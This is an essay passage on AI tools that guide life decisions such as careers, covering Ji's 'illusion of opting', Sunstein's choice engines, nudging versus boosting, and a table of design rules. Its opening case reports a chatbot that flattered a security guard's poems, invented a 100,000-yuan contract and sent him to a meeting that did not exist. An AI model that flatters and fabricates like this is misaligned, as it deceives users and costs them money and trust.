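Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI can make people less able to choose while they still appear to be choosing. The paper uses three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Opting is facing a life-changing decision as one's own, converting is taking on a new outlook under pressure, and drifting is becoming committed through small steps without noticing. A system that ranks careers and writes the application could turn opting into drifting while the user still feels in charge.

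Ji opens with a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised the poems, claimed to have negotiated a contract worth 100,000 yuan, and sent him to a meeting that did not exist. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. A more accurate chatbot would not have fabricated the contract and the meeting. Ji's other case, which is harder to fix, is a student who chooses computer science because AI makes it look valuable, while AI is also changing what programmers will do.

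Like L. A. Paul on transformative choices, Ji argues that some futures cannot be known, however good the data. In such cases, giving a probability can make an open question look settled. This is a fair criticism of a tool that reduces someone's future to a single score. It applies less to a tool that estimates a worker's odds of qualifying as a nurse without predicting whether they will come to love nursing.

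The paper's second concern is that users have unequal means. Someone with savings and well-informed friends can treat a projection as one opinion among several. For someone without them, it may become the only guide, and a bad choice may use up money and time they can't replace. The Kenyan trial, in which business owners who were already struggling did worse with an AI assistant, is consistent with this concern. But the ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou gained from AI because he had so little other guidance. A tool can be riskier for poorer users and still be better than their alternatives.

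Ji proposes three duties. "Existential honesty" means stating what the tool cannot determine and which values its guidance assumes. "Ecological rationality" means fitting guidance to people's circumstances, including how well they could recover from a mistake. For the worker, losing 3,000 a year after dropping out is an inconvenience with 20,000 in savings and a crisis with 1,000, so the tool should show the loss beside the savings. "Counterfactual reparation" means helping people return to options that bad guidance led them to give up. A tool can keep a record of those options, but somebody would have to pay for a lost year, and Ji doesn't establish who.

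The paper is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it can't show how common the illusion is. Researchers could look for it by asking users, a month after a decision, which rejected option they came closest to choosing and what would have changed their minds. Users who had drifted should find these questions hard to answer.

### What users do not want to know, and harm to others

Some people would rather not see a projection. Some households, for example, would pay to avoid home energy reports. Avoiding a projection can be reasonable. Suppose a forecast of someone's chance of divorce would change one decision in ten, gaining the reader 20 points each time, but every reader would lose 3 points to worry. On average, readers would end up one point worse off (0.1 × 20 − 3 = −1). Someone who would lose less than 2 points to worry would gain on average, but the tool can't easily tell who that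 is.

The tool can ask users which topics to leave out, but it should do so before it has calculated anything, because "There is something about your heart that you may not want to see" already reveals too much. Sunstein imagines two versions of a choice engine, Keep It Simple and Tell Me Everything. He suggests that users might choose between them, or that AI might assign one by predicting what they would choose if informed and unbiased. The second method would again rely on an idealised chooser, this time to decide what people are allowed to overlook.

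Leaving a figure out should never make an option look better. If the worker doesn't want to see the dropout rate, the tool can hide it, but it should then show the average gain for everyone who starts the course.

Harm to other people raises a different issue, because a tool that steers someone for others' benefit is not paternalistic. Sunstein suggests that a choice engine for cars could include the damage from carbon emissions, which he sets at $100 a ton as an illustration. A car that emits 20 tons less over its life would then get a $2,000 credit, perhaps enough to move it from Better to Best. He considers including the damage by default, only on request, or in a second ranking beside the ordinary one.

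A second ranking is the most transparent of the three options, because if the tool adds the credit to a score called "Best For You", the buyer can't tell whose interests the score reflects. For the worker, the tool could use a separate line to show the effects on a partner who would look after the child during night shifts. A tool may also refuse to help a user plan serious harm to others, such as hiding a debt from a business partner, and it can do so without claiming to know what is good for the user.

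### Nudging people or teaching them

A nudge changes how options appear, so that people's existing habits lead them to a better one. Automatic enrolment in a pension is a nudge because it relies on inertia. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff use "boosting" for interventions that improve people's ability to decide. Teaching Chinese farmers about compound interest was closer to a boost.

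The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that employees who save because they never opted out have not learned to plan, and may even have learned that doing nothing works out well. This objection favours boosting. A boost can carry over to other decisions, and people keep it if the tool disappears or changes owner. But it takes time and attention that the people who most need help may lack. In the Minnesota trial, general information about the pension plan had no significant effect on saving.

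Whether a tool should teach users to judge for themselves or do the task for them depends partly on how often the decision comes up. Learning to judge claims about averages could help someone assess courses, medicines and investment funds for the rest of their life. Learning how one employer's pension form works is useful only once, so it would be kinder to fill in the form for them. Career choices fall between the two, because each one is rare but raises many of the same questions.

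GPT Tutor suggests a way for a projection tool to do some of both. The tool could ask the worker to guess the dropout rate before it shows that 3 in 10 students drop out. Guessing takes ten seconds, and a worker who guessed 1 in 20 may remember to ask about the dropout rate of the next course. Some users will find this tiresome, as participants did in the experiments Miller cites. The tool should let them skip it, because forcing lessons on adults for their own good would itself be paternalistic.

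### Rules for a tool that informs

| Rule | Objection it answers |
|---|---|
| Answer requests only, unless the user has turned on warnings or delays for that type of decision | The tool interferes without consent |
| Limit delays to the time the user chose, and lift them if circumstances have changed | An earlier self controls a later one |
| Explain the order of the options and let users change it | The tool steers people without their knowledge |
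| Show outcomes, and let users set the weights | The designer defines the unbiased chooser |
| Invite users to guess or state a view first, and let them skip this | People lose judgement through disuse |
| Include less common options, and say when a range is wide because few people chose one | AI pushes people towards conventional choices |
| State what nobody can predict, and what failure would cost this user | A projection makes an open future look settled, or ignores unequal means |
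| Ask in advance which topics to leave out | Some people do not want to know |
| Put effects on other people on a separate line | Advice "for you" serves someone else |

Some of these rules can conflict. Suppose the worker asks only how much more nurses earn. Under the first rule, the tool should answer the question and stop, but "6,000 a year" alone would mislead someone who is about to pay for the course. Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference. Leaving out the dropout rate to keep the worker's hopes up would be more paternalistic than adding a sentence about it. The tool should answer that those who qualify earn 6,000 more, that 3 in 10 do not qualify, and that the average gain for everyone who starts is 3,300.
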